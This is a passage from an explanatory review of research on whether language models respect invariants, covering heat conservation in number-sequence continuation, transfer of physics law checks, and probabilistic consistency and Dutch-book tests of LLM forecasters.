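Models can also satisfy an invariant that nobody trained them to enforce. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave language models rows of three-digit numbers with no explanation. In one experiment, each row listed the temperatures along an insulated metal rod at one moment, and the model had to generate the next rows. No heat can leave an insulated rod, so the temperatures in each row must add up to the same total.

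For example, a rod might have three sections at 10, 20 and 60 degrees. At each step, the hotter section in each neighbouring pair loses a quarter of the pair's temperature difference, and the cooler section gains the same amount. The first pair exchanges 2.5 degrees and the second pair 10, so the new temperatures are 12.5, 27.5 and 50. The temperatures add up to 90 both before and after the step.

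Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 20 random starting states. Its continuations kept the total close to its true value, and closer than two standard numerical solvers did on the same coarse grid. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a conservation principle from the numbers.

The models could conserve heat without representing the total, because any accurate continuation conserves it. Repeating the last row would conserve heat exactly, but the models probably weren't doing that, since on a different equation they predicted later rows much better than repetition did. The solvers are also a weak baseline, because a solver designed to conserve heat does so to within rounding error.

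The researchers also ran the heat equation with the ends of the rod held at a fixed temperature, so that heat could escape. The models' accuracy followed the same trends, so they seem to continue whatever pattern the rows contain, including a constant total when there is one. This is a real ability, but checking would require a model to detect when its own continuation had gained heat, which the experiment doesn't test.

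### Familiar laws in unfamiliar problems

The physics models that Yang and colleagues trained with law-based tests also did better on olympiad physics and a mathematics competition, neither of which they had trained on. This shows transfer to new problems, but not necessarily to new invariants. For a model trained on conservation of energy in spring problems, a pendulum is a new problem with a familiar invariant, while conservation of charge in a circuit would be a new invariant. The model could improve on pendulum problems just by getting better at writing energy equations. Improvement on circuit problems would suggest that it had learned to look for conserved quantities in general.

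An olympiad physics problem probably involves laws that the training had already tested. Mathematics problems don't involve energy or momentum, so the gain there is more suggestive of transfer, but it amounted to three problems and could come from better planning. The scores also count right answers, so a model can improve them without breaking fewer physical laws in the answers it still gets wrong.

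*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that a model can perform perfectly on its training range without learning the underlying rule. For example, a model may learn to add three-digit binary numbers without error and still fail with four digits. It could have memorised the sums of all 64 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers without learning to carry. The argument concerns training in general and lacks measurements, but it explains why a test of learned checking has to include cases outside the training range.

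Researchers could test for transfer directly using the library of law templates behind the tests. They could remove every template about momentum, train one model with the reduced library and another with outcome rewards alone, and count how often each breaks conservation of momentum on new problems. They would also have to remove momentum from the worked solutions and reference descriptions used in training. If the model trained with the reduced library broke the law less often, even among its wrong answers, that would be evidence of transfer.

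Models could do better on such a test. Yang and colleagues cite *CMT-Benchmark*, a set of research-level physics problems on which leading models gave final expressions that broke symmetry, scaling or dimensional consistency.

### Are consistent forecasts more accurate?

Researchers can compare consistency with accuracy in forecasting, because the events eventually happen or don't. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

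*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini with ten rules of probability. For each rule, it reports the correlation between how badly the forecasters broke the rule and their Brier scores. The table gives the correlations for six of the rules, on questions from prediction markets and on questions that a model wrote from news articles. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would satisfy the rule.

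| Rule | Correlation, markets | Correlation, news | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |

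A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies seven of the ten rules and breaks the last three in the table. Two of those three, the rules about conditional probabilities, correlate best with accuracy, as one would expect if a rule is informative only when lazy answers break it. However, the study covered few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency improves accuracy.

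Newer models still break the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's return the next day, with each question in a separate conversation. In one example, a model gave a probability of 40% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the neighbouring range, and 81.67% to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A gambler who bet on each part and against the combination would win about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it is possible exactly when a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent.

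The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for gpt-oss-120b to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. This made gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, the most consistent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this agreement could come from models whose training data ran past the forecast dates, because reproducing known outcomes makes forecasts both accurate and consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% can't be exploited by a Dutch book.

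Consistency depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When gpt-oss-120b received all 14 questions about a stock in one query, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so the model could evidently apply the rules when the related events were side by side. Asking again didn't help much, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five attempts, and some irrelevant remarks made the inconsistency worse. The effect of how questions are asked may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts for prediction markets, was more favourable and found that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably.

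Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster consistent. Their software asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its opposite, then adjusted the answers to agree. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other rules. The study is the second test of held-out invariants, but it covered only one small model, and it can't show whether learning transfers because the software adjusted the forecasts without training the model.

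Yuan and colleagues explain why adjusting probabilities to make them consistent may not help. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five points can't be more likely than winning by at least one. Moving both probabilities to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

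The trained model, Qwen3.6-35B, takes a group of related questions and GPT-5.1's reasoning on each as well as its forecasts, then gives a new probability for every question. Training gave about equal weight to penalties for inaccurate forecasts, broken rules and large departures from the original forecasts. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

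| Method | Brier score | Violations of sum rules | Violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Perfect consistency came with a small gain in accuracy in one case and a loss in another. Most of the trained model's gain depended on seeing the reasoning, since a version trained without it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Comparing the evidence behind conflicting forecasts therefore seems to matter more than removing the conflict. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the result can't show that learning consistency makes a model more accurate.

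Consistency improved by a large absolute amount. When exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, their probabilities should sum to 1. The original probabilities typically missed that sum by about 0.47, and the revised ones by about 0.15. The test questions were new, but they used the same three kinds of rule as the training: opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another. The experiment doesn't test whether the model's probabilities would also satisfy the rule for conditional probabilities.

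Training can improve other forms of consistency too. A model's probabilities for the answers to a question shouldn't drift just because it keeps sampling answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to reduce this drift without lowering their accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on demonstrations of Bayesian reasoning, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, also improved on new tasks. But the updating rule is the same in every task, so the models could have improved by applying one familiar invariant more widely.
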